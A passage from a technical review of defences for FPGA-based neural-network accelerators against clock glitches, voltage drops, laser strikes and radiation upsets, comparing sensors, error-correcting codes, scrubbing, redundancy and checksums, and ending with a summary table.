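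The same method allows a rough check of the DPU results. Agiakatsikas and colleagues counted 59 million essential bits in their DPU design. Multiplying that count by 12.5% and by the measured 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² per bit gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ cm², about 1.6 times the misclassification cross-section from the neutron beam. Applying the 12.5% to all 143 million configuration bits gives four times the beam figure. Emulation should give the higher number, because each emulated fault was tested on 500 images, whereas the beam test probably restarted the board after a few dozen. The beam figure also includes upsets in block RAM, and the two tests used different boards, so agreement within a factor of four is about as good as one could expect.

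## Defences that detect or prevent the disturbance

Designers can keep a disturbance from reaching the accelerator, or they can detect it and discard the affected result. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *NonSense* that besides sensing the disturbance, the chip has to respond before the attacker succeeds.

Engineers designed most of these sensors to protect secret keys, so the usual response to an alarm is to erase the key. An accelerator can instead discard the answer and run the image again, which takes about 8.5 ms for ResNet50 on a DPU. False alarms therefore do much less harm in a neural-network accelerator, so its designers can make the alarm more sensitive. An attacker could still trigger the alarm on every image and stop the network from answering, but the operator would notice.

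### Clock sources and clock monitors

If an oscillator on the chip generates the clock, an attacker has no external clock input to glitch. But on-chip oscillators are less stable than external crystals, so most FPGA designs feed an external clock into a PLL. The PLL can let a glitch through while still signalling a lock. Cetin and colleagues warn against relying on the lock signal, and describe an experiment in which liquid nitrogen stopped a PLL's output without changing it.

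Microchip's *Clock Glitch Monitor* describes a detector built into PolarFire chips. The detector compares each clock period with the previous one and reports an error if the new one is much shorter or longer. It ignores small changes, since temperature and supply voltage also cause those. It monitors the master clock of the system controller, the block that manages the chip, so it may not detect a glitch on a separate clock that drives an accelerator.

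He, Su and Yang (2025), in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation*, tested a monitor that can work with any clock. It uses an adjustable chain of gates whose delay matches the normal length of the clock's high phase. If the clock's falling edge arrives outside an acceptance window around the expected moment, the monitor raises an alarm in the same cycle. The monitor can also detect voltage glitches, because a voltage drop slows the chain and makes the clock seem to fall too early.

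They injected 12 kinds of glitch into a 250 MHz clock, with 100 trials for each kind and window setting. Three kinds change only the low phase of the clock, so they added a second monitor for that phase. With a window of 400 ps or less, the two monitors detected every kind reliably. With a window of 500 ps or more, the monitors could not distinguish eight of the kinds from ordinary clock jitter. A narrower window catches more glitches but also makes false alarms from normal noise more likely.

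On the KV260, Ordoñez and Yang shortened clock periods by at least 500 ps, the same width as the glitches in He and colleagues' test. A similar pair of monitors on the DSP clock should therefore detect the KV260 attack. However, He and colleagues used custom 65 nm chips. An FPGA user would have to build the chain from lookup tables and prefabricated wires, which makes fine adjustment harder.

Each monitor occupies 1,500 µm², so placing one every half millimetre on a 10 by 10 mm chip would take 400 monitors and cover 0.6% of the area. Together they would draw about 0.2 watts, based on the average power that He and colleagues measured at 250 MHz.

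The monitor also adjusts to slow changes, so that ageing and weather don't cause false alarms. It raised no alarm while the temperature rose gradually from −40 to 125°C, but reacted to freeze spray and hot air. A slow fall in voltage delays gates much as a temperature change does, so the monitor might adjust to gradual undervolting instead of reporting it.

An attacker who can insert a switch into the accelerator's clock line, as in the three clock-glitch experiments, could probably also remove a clock monitor. Monitors are more useful against someone who tampers with the external clock input.

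### Why a voltage monitor can be too slow

AMD's chips contain a converter that measures the supply voltage at intervals and raises an alarm if a reading is too low or too high. AMD's *Differences from Previous Generations* (2025) gives a rate of 8,000 samples per second for Versal chips, or one every 125 µs. The converter in the older 7 Series chips takes up to a million samples per second, but divides them between the core voltage and other measurements. Neither converter detects a voltage drop that begins and ends between two readings.

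The table compares these rates with those of a delay sensor that Cetin and colleagues built from FPGA logic. The voltage drop lasts 10 ns, like one strike in DeepStrike.

| Sensor | Time between readings | Chance of a reading during one 10 ns drop |
|---|---|---|
| Versal monitor | 125 µs | 1 in 12,500 |
| 7 Series monitor | 1 µs at best | 1 in 100 |
| Delay sensor in FPGA logic | 3.3 ns | Certain, with about three readings |

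These probabilities are for instantaneous readings. A real converter takes a little time to capture its input, so it can average a short drop with the normal voltage around it.

Repeated voltage strikes are easier to detect than a single one. A monitor that read the core voltage every microsecond would detect about 45 of the 4,500 strikes in the most damaging DeepStrike attack, but it would usually miss an attack that needs only one well-timed drop.

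Averaging makes the alarm less sensitive to brief voltage drops. Versal's monitor can average up to 16 samples, and according to AMD's *Alarms* (2025), the alarm then responds to the average. If one of the 16 samples is 100 mV too low, the average falls by about 6 mV. That is less than 1% of a 0.8 V supply, which is within the ±1% accuracy that AMD's *System Monitor and XADC* gives for the supply sensors.

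In *Chypnosis*, an independent test, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) lowered the core voltage of a 7 Series chip until its logic stopped switching but its memory cells kept their contents. They wanted to freeze the chip and read its secrets, not to cause wrong answers. The alarm caught a voltage drop that took about 400 µs but missed one that took about 80 µs, even though the converter can take a reading every microsecond.

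Mitard and colleagues suggest that readings take longer to come out of the converter than its sampling rate implies, and that its control registers stop working at low voltage. The second problem matters less for a brief glitch, because the registers can work again once the voltage recovers. The test therefore shows that the alarm can be slow, but not how short a glitch it would catch.

In *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, AMD states that it believes two of its 7 Series families are affected. In December 2025, it still listed the Zynq UltraScale+ family, which most of the DPU experiments used, as under investigation.

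### What happens after the alarm

Mitard and colleagues tested a clock sensor based on a PLL's lock signal. The sensor detected that the falling voltage had stopped the clock, but the response circuit could not overwrite the secret data without another clock edge. AMD suggests pairing a clock monitor with a reset that works without a clock. This handles a stopped clock, but Cetin and colleagues note that such a monitor can miss a short glitch if the clock keeps running.

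The response to an alarm can also pass through several stages of software. According to AMD's *PLM Secure Lockdown Flow* (2025), an alarm on a Versal chip first goes to code in read-only memory, which can clear only the part that manages the chip. To clear the programmable logic, that code has to interrupt the firmware, which then sends further instructions. A DPU might deliver its output before this finishes, especially if the glitch hits the network's last layer.

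PolarFire chips send the alarm directly to the user's circuit. According to Microchip's *Device-Level Anti-Tamper Features*, that circuit can request a reset or a lockdown, but if it does not respond, the design keeps running. The accelerator's owner therefore has to connect the alarm to a response, such as setting a flag that marks the current answer as suspect. Holding each answer until the monitor has taken its next reading would delay it by up to 125 µs on a Versal chip. This delay is small for a network that takes several milliseconds, but it would help only if the monitor detected the glitch.

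### Delay sensors built from FPGA logic

Designers can build faster sensors from the FPGA's own logic. A time-to-digital converter sends a signal down a chain of identical elements and records how many it has passed when the next clock edge arrives. The signal passes fewer elements when the voltage drops. A ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously, also slows down when the voltage drops, but a circuit has to count its oscillations for a while to detect the change.

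Ring oscillators and time-to-digital converters also react to heat and age, which makes it hard to choose an alarm threshold. Cetin and colleagues aged an AMD Spartan-7 for 535 hours at 85°C and 20% above its normal core voltage. The ring oscillator slowed by 2.6%, while the time-to-digital converter's reading fell by 44%, from 58.0 elements to 32.4. Ageing alone could trigger an alarm whose threshold was set when the chip was new.

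Cetin and colleagues attribute the 44% change to slower signals in the chain. But if the chain slowed by 2.6%, as the ring oscillator did, a reading of 58 would fall by only one or two elements, so slower signals can't be the whole explanation. Much of the change may have come from the clocks and wiring that feed the chain, because the reading also depends on when the signal enters it. Other designs could therefore drift much less. A few weeks of harsh treatment also doesn't show how far a sensor would drift in several years of ordinary use.

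Regular recalibration would correct for ageing, but an attacker could exploit it by gradually changing the voltage or temperature until the sensor treats unsafe conditions as normal. Cetin and colleagues recommend recalibrating only under trusted conditions and limiting how far the threshold can move. One temperature correction for the whole chip would not be enough, because when they placed 79 sensors across another FPGA, heating sped up some and slowed others.

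A sensor must also experience the same voltage drop as the accelerator. *GlitchSnipe* (Dana, Monfared and colleagues, 2026) found that supply disturbances of different frequencies affect different parts of a chip. An attacker could therefore look for a frequency that disturbs the accelerator but barely affects the nearest sensor. The paper tested attacks on small control circuits and a cipher, not a neural network. It also found that small changes in a design's position could make it more or less vulnerable, so designers could test several layouts and choose the least sensitive.

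### Wider timing margins

A slower clock gives delayed signals more time to arrive, whatever caused the delay, and it removed the errors from Salami and colleagues' undervolted DPU. Unlike a sensor, the wider timing margin prevents errors without having to detect the disturbance.

The Stratix 10 experiment gives some idea of how much margin is enough. The strongest attack cut the accelerator's spare clock speed from between 27% and 31% to 18%, which means it slowed the critical signals by about 8% to 11%. An accelerator with 15% spare clock speed would probably have kept its accuracy under the same attack, but a stronger surge or a weaker board could require more margin.

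Margin offers less protection against clock glitches, because an attacker with direct control of the clock can make a period as short as needed. It works better with a PLL. A circuit that used less than three quarters of its clock period would tolerate the worst glitch that Leuenberger and colleagues got through an UltraScale+ PLL, but it would give up about a quarter of its possible speed.

Designers sometimes also add delays so that signals arrive at times that do not depend on secret data, as *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) describes. This makes it harder to learn a key from faults, but it would not keep an accelerator from capturing late values. Neither approach stops a laser or a particle from flipping a stored bit.

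### Power limits for customers who share an FPGA

Separate power supplies within one chip would protect customers much as separate chips do, but customers on the FPGAs in these experiments share a supply network. The Stratix 10 tests showed that keeping their circuits in separate regions makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

A limit on average power would miss short surges. A circuit that draws an extra 5 A at 0.85 V for 10 ns, once every 100 µs, raises average power by only about 0.4 mW. An effective limit would have to restrict how much logic a customer can switch at once, which could also slow legitimate accelerators.

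Another option is to turn off the attacking circuit when the voltage falls. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) reports that this can prevent a crash but not a timing fault, because timing faults occur earlier in the voltage drop. The system still detects the attack, so the victim can discard its answer.

Sensors in several places may help the provider find the source of a voltage drop. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) reports that Provelengios and colleagues measured the largest drop near the circuit that caused it. The provider could then move the customer running that circuit to a separate chip or cancel the account. Xu and colleagues, however, expect that tracing a very brief attack would take a lot of manual work. They add that a power monitor on the board does not show which customer is responsible, so the provider might have to reset the whole FPGA.

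The victim can protect its own outputs without identifying the attacker. A sensor inside the victim's region only has to detect that the voltage was too low while the network was running.

### Screening designs before loading them

Providers can also inspect a customer's design before loading it. According to Xu and colleagues, Amazon's F1 service ran AMD's design rule checks on submitted designs and rejected obvious ring oscillators. An attacker can evade a rule against simple feedback loops by putting a register or latch in the loop.

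Pattern scanning compares a design with known malicious circuits, as antivirus software does with files, so it needs an update whenever someone invents a new malicious circuit. Machine learning could recognise variations that no fixed pattern covers. One method trains a neural network of the kind used for images on raw configuration files, while another, MaliGNNoma, analyses a graph of the gates and their connections. Xu and colleagues describe these methods but give no detection rates.

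Their main objection applies to any check that looks only at a circuit's structure. Switching power is approximately

P ≈ V² · f · C,

where V is the supply voltage, f is how often the gates switch and C is the capacitance they charge. The structure largely determines C, but f also depends on the data. If ordinary images make a tenth of the gates switch in each cycle and another input makes them all switch, the same circuit draws ten times as much switching power. A neural network's owner can change both the inputs and the weights after the check.

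Xu and colleagues used a neural network called PWNN to disturb a neighbouring cipher, and it passed AMD's rule checks. They argue that it would probably also evade pattern scanners and machine-learning detectors, but they did not test this. A provider could reject any design that would draw too much power if every gate switched at once, but that would block many benign accelerators as well as PWNN.

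Run-time monitoring avoids this problem because it measures the voltage drop itself, whatever data or circuit caused it. Xu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring together with error detection and correction. Screening still has some value because it can keep out the simplest and most powerful attack circuits, so the sensors and timing margins only have to handle weaker ones.

### Laser detectors and protective packages

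A laser can flip a bit without changing the clock or noticeably lowering the chip's supply voltage, so the sensors described above may not react. A nearby ring oscillator can detect the laser if the light or its heat changes the oscillation. Designers can feed the oscillator's signal into a PLL and treat a loss of lock as an alarm.

Mitard and colleagues mention that researchers have used ring oscillators and time-to-digital converters to detect laser probing, in which an attacker reads data from reflected light. Mitard and colleagues took about 35 minutes to probe a single flip-flop, which gives a heat-sensitive detector plenty of time to detect the laser. A laser pulse that flips a bit may last only nanoseconds, so a detector that works against probing might miss it.

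The small laser spot also makes it hard to protect the whole chip. If each detector could detect a laser within 50 µm, a 10 by 10 mm chip would need almost 13,000 detectors, even if their detection areas covered the chip without overlapping. Detectors built from lookup tables cannot go inside block RAM, where an accelerator stores many of its weights.

Chip makers can place light or current sensors more densely. He et al. cite designs that increased chip area by 3% to 28%, and conclude that such protection is enough against most laser attacks. These percentages don't measure how many attacks the sensors detect, and the 28% figure comes from a cipher circuit, not an accelerator with large memories. FPGA customers cannot add such sensors to a finished chip.

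Keeping the attacker away from the silicon may be more practical. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) suggests coatings and tamper-responsive enclosures for high-risk devices. PolarFire chips have a metal mesh that detects cutting, according to Microchip's *Tamper Detection Flags*. But the mesh is in the upper metal layers on the front of the chip, and lasers normally enter through the back.

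A sealed enclosure can also keep out electromagnetic probes and make the supply wires harder to reach. Mitard and colleagues suggest running the core supply through the inner layers of the circuit board, so that an attacker has to drill or mill the board to reach it. Neither measure protects against attacks from another customer's circuit on the same chip.

### Neutrons and the choice of chip

Natural neutrons pass easily through packages and enclosures. A neutron that flips a bit doesn't disturb the clock or the shared supply, so clock and voltage monitors can't detect it. Laser detectors would respond only if the neutron struck on or very near one of their own circuits, and even then the bit would already have flipped.

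Designers can instead choose a less sensitive chip. Some radiation-tolerant FPGAs use memory cells with extra transistors that help restore a bit after a hit, which reduces upsets but does not eliminate them. Flash-based FPGAs may avoid configuration upsets entirely, as Microchip claims for PolarFire.

In the neutron test of the DPU, configuration memory accounted for only about 20% of the upsets in the memory the design used. Removing those upsets could still prevent many misclassifications, since the emulation results suggest that configuration faults alone could have caused all the misclassifications seen in the beam. However, the DPU runs on AMD's chips, so switching to PolarFire would also require a different accelerator.

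A flash-based FPGA still needs protection for its data. In a test by Nijsink and colleagues, neutrons flipped weight bits on such a chip. Microchip lists error correction for on-chip memory among the PolarFire's reliability features.

Flash also makes built-in detectors more reliable. Microchip's *Tamper* explains that flash bits can lock the settings of the PolarFire's tamper detector so that an upset cannot change them. On an SRAM-based FPGA, a particle can disable a sensor built from lookup tables by flipping one of its configuration bits. But flash does not stop voltage attacks. Cetin and colleagues report that a fast enough supply drop also stopped the clock on a PolarFire chip before the chip could erase its secrets.

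## Defences that correct or expose the resulting error

Sensors miss some attacks, and clock and voltage monitors don't detect neutron strikes. Designers can also look for the error itself, whatever caused it, in stored bits, in the arithmetic or in the network's final output. Whether this works depends mostly on where the error is and how long it lasts.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code stores extra check bits with each word of data. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) use a common version in their design for a satellite chip that runs neural networks. This code adds 7 check bits to each 32-bit word, which takes 22% more memory. It can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two.

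Such codes protected the ordinary processor beside the DPU in the 2021 neutron test. Agiakatsikas and colleagues counted about 390 upsets in the processor's caches and related memories. Either the hardware corrected the flipped bit, or the system discarded the damaged copy and loaded a new one. The system still crashed 89 times, so the codes didn't protect everything it needed.

Three or more flips in one word can defeat this code. Chip makers reduce the risk by assigning neighbouring cells to different words. A laser shot that flips ten adjacent cells might then change one bit in each of ten words, and the code could correct them all.

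A code protects a value only after the hardware has encoded it. If a multiplier produces a wrong result because a signal arrived late, the memory stores that result with matching check bits. The Deep-Dup attack would also go undetected, because the repeated weight packet has valid check bits both times. A check that covered each packet's position in the sequence could expose the repeat.

### Scrubbing

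*FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* distinguishes blind scrubbing, which rewrites configuration memory on a schedule, from readback scrubbing, which reads the memory first and rewrites only the parts that contain errors.

A faulty circuit can keep producing answers until it is repaired. In *Combining Fault Tolerance Techniques and COTS SoC Accelerators for Payload Processing*, Leon, Papatheofanous and colleagues (2025) measured 18 ms for AMD's repair controller to correct one 404-byte block, in which time a DPU running ResNet50 would process about two images. Finding the error can take much longer. In *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators*, Cora, Vacca and colleagues (2026) report that reading back the whole configuration, comparing it with a clean copy and reloading it takes several seconds, enough time to process hundreds of images. Without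 scrubbing, however, the fault could last for months.

Scrubbing also does not correct any wrong data that the faulty circuit has already produced. If the fault put the control logic into a wrong state, the accelerator may need a reset even after the configuration is correct again.

### Three copies and a vote

Triple modular redundancy can give the right answer while one copy is faulty, but without repair, upsets accumulate until a second copy fails. Leon and colleagues tested this on a small AMD FPGA running a signal-processing filter, not a neural network. They injected 10,000 configuration faults, one every 4 ms.

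| Protection | Share of the test with correct output | Lookup tables used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 609 |
| Triple modular redundancy | 1% | 1,316 |
| Scrubbing | 22% | 2,021 |
| Scrubbing and triple modular redundancy | 45% | 2,727 |
| Both, plus reloading of faulty copies and an external timer that resets a stalled chip | 72% | 3,756 |

These percentages don't predict how a real device would perform. The chip in the DPU neutron test would get an upset about every 75 years at sea level, whereas this filter got 250 per second. The filter test also favoured the larger designs, because every design received the same number of faults. In a particle beam, a design with six times as much logic would get more upsets.

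Many accelerators are too big to duplicate on the same chip. The DPU in the neutron test used 55% of the chip's DSP blocks and 57% of its block RAM, so even a second copy would not have fitted.

### When the copies fail together

Suppose each of three copies gives a wrong result with probability p = 0.001, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least two copies are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003,

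or about 3 times in a million. This assumes that any two wrong copies outvote the right one, although in practice they would have to agree on the same wrong answer.

Now suppose that 10% of each copy's failures hit all three at once. These shared failures have a probability of 100 in a million, and the remaining independent failures add about 2, for a total of about 102 in a million. Tripling the circuit then cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 10, instead of more than 300. Using five copies would hardly help, because the shared failures would remain.

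A shared clock can cause this kind of failure. Identical copies processing the same data have nearly the same slow paths, so a clock period too short for one copy is probably too short for all of them. If each copy captures its previous value, the copies agree and the vote does not detect the error. A drop in a shared supply voltage can have the same effect, though one copy may fail before the others because of differences in position.

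Replicated accelerators also often share the connection to the processor and memory. Darvishi found silent errors on such a connection in a neutron test, and describes earlier fault-injection work in which errors appeared in transfers to several circuits at once. All the copies can also read the same corrupted weight from memory, so Leon and colleagues voted on the data entering the FPGA as well as on the results. Darvishi recommends separating the copies' wiring so that one upset is less likely to affect several of them.

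The copies can also do the same work at different times. Tedeschi and colleagues run two copies one clock cycle apart, compare the results and repeat the calculation if they differ. A very short disturbance then hits the copies at different steps, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. But a voltage drop of 10 ns, as in DeepStrike, would last five of this chip's 2 ns cycles and could disturb both copies.

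In gate-level simulations, this design had 96% fewer faulty runs than an unprotected one. It took up 15% more area and lost 48% of its throughput. When errors matter less, the two halves can work on different data, which cuts the throughput loss to 5%. The simulations did not include clock or voltage glitches. The chip has fixed gates, so repeating a calculation normally clears the error. On an FPGA, a flipped configuration bit could make the copies disagree every time, and the accelerator would keep retrying until something repaired the bit.

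### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Selective hardening protects the parts of a circuit where errors do the most harm. *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) compares full and selective hardening on a processor built from FPGA logic. Tripling the whole processor added about 180% to the area and gave a reliability gain of 0.93 (higher is better). Tripling only the sensitive parts added just under 60% and gave 0.82, while duplicating them added 23% and gave 0.55.

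Libano's team injected faults into each layer of a neural network and tripled only the layers where faults were most likely to cause misclassifications, according to Tedeschi and colleagues. This makes sense if each layer has its own hardware and some layers are clearly more sensitive. In Souvatzoglou's 1-bit network, however, flipped configuration bits caused misclassifications at nearly the same rate in every layer.

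In that network, triplicating the sensitive 32-bit register that holds the weight addresses would be a better choice. It would take 64 more flip-flops and a small voting circuit.

A DPU runs every layer of a network on the same hardware, so designers cannot protect one layer's circuit separately. They could protect the control logic, as Tedeschi and colleagues did by triplicating their accelerator's controller. The controller grew by 240% but still took up only about 10% of the accelerator.

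### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's arithmetic can be written as matrix multiplication, C = AB. Libano, Rech and Brunhaver (2021), in *Efficient Error Detection for Matrix Multiplication with Systolic Arrays on FPGAs*, check each product with a single number:

sum of all entries in C = Σ (total of column z in A) × (total of row z in B),

where the sum on the right runs over every column z of A and the matching row of B.

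For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then C = AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 134. The column totals of A are 4 and 6 and the row totals of B are 11 and 15, so the expected sum is 4 × 11 + 6 × 15, which is also 134. If a fault changes the 50 to 18, the entries of C add up to 102 and the check detects the error.

The check needs far fewer operations than the multiplication. Multiplying two 256-by-256 matrices takes 16.8 million multiply-and-add steps, while checking the result takes about 200,000 operations, or 1.2% as many. Libano and colleagues calculate that the check would add between 0.35% and 0.81% to the arithmetic in the convolutional layers of three well-known image classifiers.

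Researchers injected more than 623,000 faults into an FPGA accelerator, and its checking circuit detected 97.4% of them. They attribute the misses to faults in the control signals, the interface or the checking circuit itself. Two errors that cancel out, such as +32 and −32, would also go undetected. Faults in the checking circuit can also cause false alarms, which had a probability of 2.39% in tests on a 4-by-4 array. This probability should be lower in larger arrays, where the checking circuit is a smaller share of the design.

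The check shows that the hardware correctly multiplied the two matrices it received. If B already contains a corrupted weight, both sides of the equation include it and still match. Designers could detect such corruption by calculating B's row totals in advance from a clean weight file. This would also expose many errors introduced while the weights are transferred to the chip.

Similar checks can catch timing faults. *Safe Overclocking for CNN Accelerators through Algorithm-Level Error Detection* describes an FPGA accelerator that used such a check to run above its safe clock speed, raising throughput by up to 60%. *A High-Level Approach for Energy Efficiency Improvement of FPGAs by Voltage Trimming* reports the same idea on undervolted boards running a small network. A brief glitch that corrupts the arithmetic should leave the same kind of mismatch, though neither test used one.

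### Checksums that test the hardware

Cora and colleagues use checksums to test the circuit instead of the network's results. After each matrix multiplication, their accelerator processes a few test inputs and compares the results with weight totals it recorded during loading. This takes three extra clock cycles.

A test for configuration faults detected about 94% on average across four networks, in an experiment that injected 20,000 faults one at a time. When the test finds a fault, a processor reloads only the part of the FPGA that contains the accelerator, and the network continues from its last correct operation. Reloading that part took 10.5 ms on a ZCU102 board, compared with about 15 seconds for the whole chip.

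The test can find a persistent fault, but it would miss a glitch that corrupts the real calculation and ends before the test inputs arrive. A checksum on the product itself could catch the resulting error.

Cora and colleagues say the test adds 0.31% to the accelerator's area. But in their resource tables, the number of lookup tables the accelerator uses rises by more than 9% on both boards, so the 0.31% probably refers to something else. Even that increase is far less than a second copy would need.

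### Recomputing results on the processor

An accelerator's companion processor often has spare time while the network runs. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (Malik, Suvizi and colleagues, 2026) uses that time to check the accelerator. A fast software model recomputes selected results. If they differ from the accelerator's, a much slower model simulates the circuit gate by gate, starting from the last saved state. The processor then writes the corrected state back to the FPGA.

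Malik and colleagues studied a version of LeNet-5 that classified small photographs. Errors in the largest products of the fully connected layers caused most of the misclassifications, and checking the top 30% of products gave a detection rate of at least 95%. The method needs no second accelerator, whereas duplication roughly doubled both the logic and its power use across 11 test circuits. This comparison leaves out the processor's extra work.

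The processor also uses different hardware and code, so it is less likely than a second FPGA copy to produce the same error. But the method relies on the processor and its memory being correct, and an attacker who knows which products the processor checks could target the ones it doesn't check.

Malik and colleagues copied the circuit's state out of the FPGA, flipped bits in the copy, and compared it with the software model. This shows that the comparison can find a wrong value once it appears in the saved data. The detection rate is little evidence of how well the method handles real glitches or particles, because they did not disturb the running circuit.

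Timing is another problem. One fully connected layer took 44 µs on the FPGA, but checking 30% of it took the processor 170 µs. The accelerator would have to wait, or the processor could check only some images. Saving the circuit's state took another 31 ms. Malik and colleagues describe doing this at regular intervals, for instance after each layer, but elsewhere they say the overhead arises only after a fault. They also describe the interruption as lasting a few milliseconds, which fits the 5.7 ms final write-back but not the additional 32 ms spent emulating the correct state.

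### Range limits

A range limit replaces any value outside the network's normal range with the nearest value inside it. Tedeschi and colleagues describe two such methods, FT-ClipAct and Ranger, which set their limits from the values seen in fault-free operation. The check needs only one or two comparisons per value.

Range limits should help most with floating-point numbers, where one flipped bit can produce an enormous value. They help less on a DPU, whose 8-bit format already keeps values small. Suppose the normal maximum score is 90, the correct class scores 60, and a glitch raises another class to 120. The limit lowers the wrong score to 90, but that class still wins. It would be safer to treat the 120 as a sign of an error and run the image again. Range limits cannot detect errors that stay within the normal range.

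### Repeating the inference

Running every image twice doubles the work, but repeating a run only after an alarm adds very little. A repeat helps if the cause of the error has gone. After a brief glitch, the second run is normally correct, and a mismatch between the two answers exposes the fault. A third run can then determine which answer to use. If a voltage drop corrupted weights on their way to the chip, fetching them again also fixes the error.

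Rerunning a calculation may not expose a persistent fault, because the fault can produce the same wrong answer every time, as it did when Libano's team reran images in their neutron tests. For the rerun to help, the system must first reload the weights or the configuration, or move the calculation to different hardware. Any steady undervolting must also end before the rerun.

An attacker who can time one glitch to the start of an inference may be able to repeat it in the second run. A random delay before the vulnerable step makes this harder. Ordoñez and Yang's defence, which shuffles the order of the class scores, should also help because the same glitch would then damage different classes in each run.

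### What hashes and readback prove

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. If the hash of the weight file matches the owner's record, the file is almost certainly unchanged. This check does not cover the working copy in external memory or the fragments in the accelerator's buffers. The system could also hash the working copy, but the weights could still change on their way to the chip.

Configuration readback compares the bits in the running FPGA with a reference copy. A match shows that those bits were correct when the system read them. It can miss a bit that a particle flips afterwards, or one that spoiled an earlier answer but has since been repaired by scrubbing. The comparison also has to skip data that changes during normal operation, such as intermediate values in block RAM. If a supplier hid a Trojan in the original design, the readback would still match because the reference copy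 contains the Trojan too.

Checking the weight file and the circuit does not reveal a transient fault during an inference. After a clock glitch, both are correct and only the answer is wrong. To find such an error, the system has to check the computation itself, for instance with a checksum or a second run.

### Checking the final classification step

*A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds two checks to softmax. The program confirms that each loop has covered every class and that the final probabilities add up to 1.

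The countermeasure calculates every exponential again before dividing by the total, so if a glitch ends the first loop early, the probabilities add up to more than 1 and the check fails. Suppose the glitch ends the loop after class 0, so the total contains only that class's exponential. If the program divided the stored values by this total instead, class 0 would get a probability of 1 and every other class a probability of 0. The check would then pass, because these add up to 1.

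Without the checks, clock glitches reduced the accuracy of a digit classifier from 97.7% to 9.8%, and voltage glitches reduced it to 12.5%. With them, the device detected every attack on softmax and stopped. The test used a microcontroller, not an FPGA. The same code could run on the processor next to a DPU, but a dedicated softmax circuit would need its own version of the checks. The checks also do not verify the scores entering softmax, so they would miss the KV260 attack, which corrupted those scores.

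For a circuit that only picks the highest score, a second pass could check that no score exceeds the reported winner's. This should expose the *Precision Strike* attack unless the attacker also glitches the second pass.

### Which defences work against which faults

In this table, E marks entries based on experiments, including fault-injection tests, and R marks entries based on reasoning.

| Defence | Clock glitch | Voltage fault | Laser | Radiation |
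|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock monitor | Detects it (E, custom chip) | May detect a sudden drop (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Built-in voltage alarm | No (R) | Catches slow drops, can miss fast ones (E) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Delay sensor in FPGA logic | May detect a short period (R) | Detects nearby drops (E) | Only close to the sensor (R) | No (R) |
| Wider timing margin | Mild glitches only (R) | Prevents errors up to a limit (E) | No (R) | Only slowed wiring (R) |
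| Screening of customers' designs | No (R) | Incomplete; PWNN passed rule checks (E) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Sealed enclosure | Hinders physical access (R) | Hinders physical access, not co-tenants (R) | Yes, while intact (R) | Not against neutrons (R) |
| Flash-based configuration | No (R) | No (R) | Unclear (R) | Configuration only (vendor's claim); data bits still flip (E) |
| Error-correcting code | No (R) | Some undervolted memory errors (R) | Isolated flips in memory (R) | Most upsets in protected memory (E) |
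| Scrubbing | No (R) | No (R) | Configuration flips (R) | Configuration upsets (E) |
| Triple modular redundancy with scrubbing | Weak; copies can fail together (R) | Weak; copies can fail together (R) | If only one copy is hit (R) | Yes (E) |
| Checksum on matrix products | Steady overclocking (E); glitches likely (R) | Steady undervolting (E); glitches likely (R) | Errors in the product (R) | Errors in the product (E) |
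| Checksum test of the hardware | Usually misses it (R) | Usually misses brief drops (R) | Persistent circuit faults (R) | Persistent circuit faults (E) |
| Emulated Integrity Replica | Errors in checked results (R) | Errors in checked results (R) | Errors in checked results (R) | Flipped bits in saved data (E) |
| Range limits | Extreme values only (R) | Extreme values only (R) | Extreme values only (R) | Extreme values only (R) |
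| Repeated inference | If the glitch does not recur (R) | If the voltage has recovered (R) | Transient faults only (R) | Does not expose persistent faults (E) |
| Checks on softmax | Yes (E, microcontroller) | Yes (E, microcontroller) | Some errors within softmax (R) | Some errors within softmax (R) |
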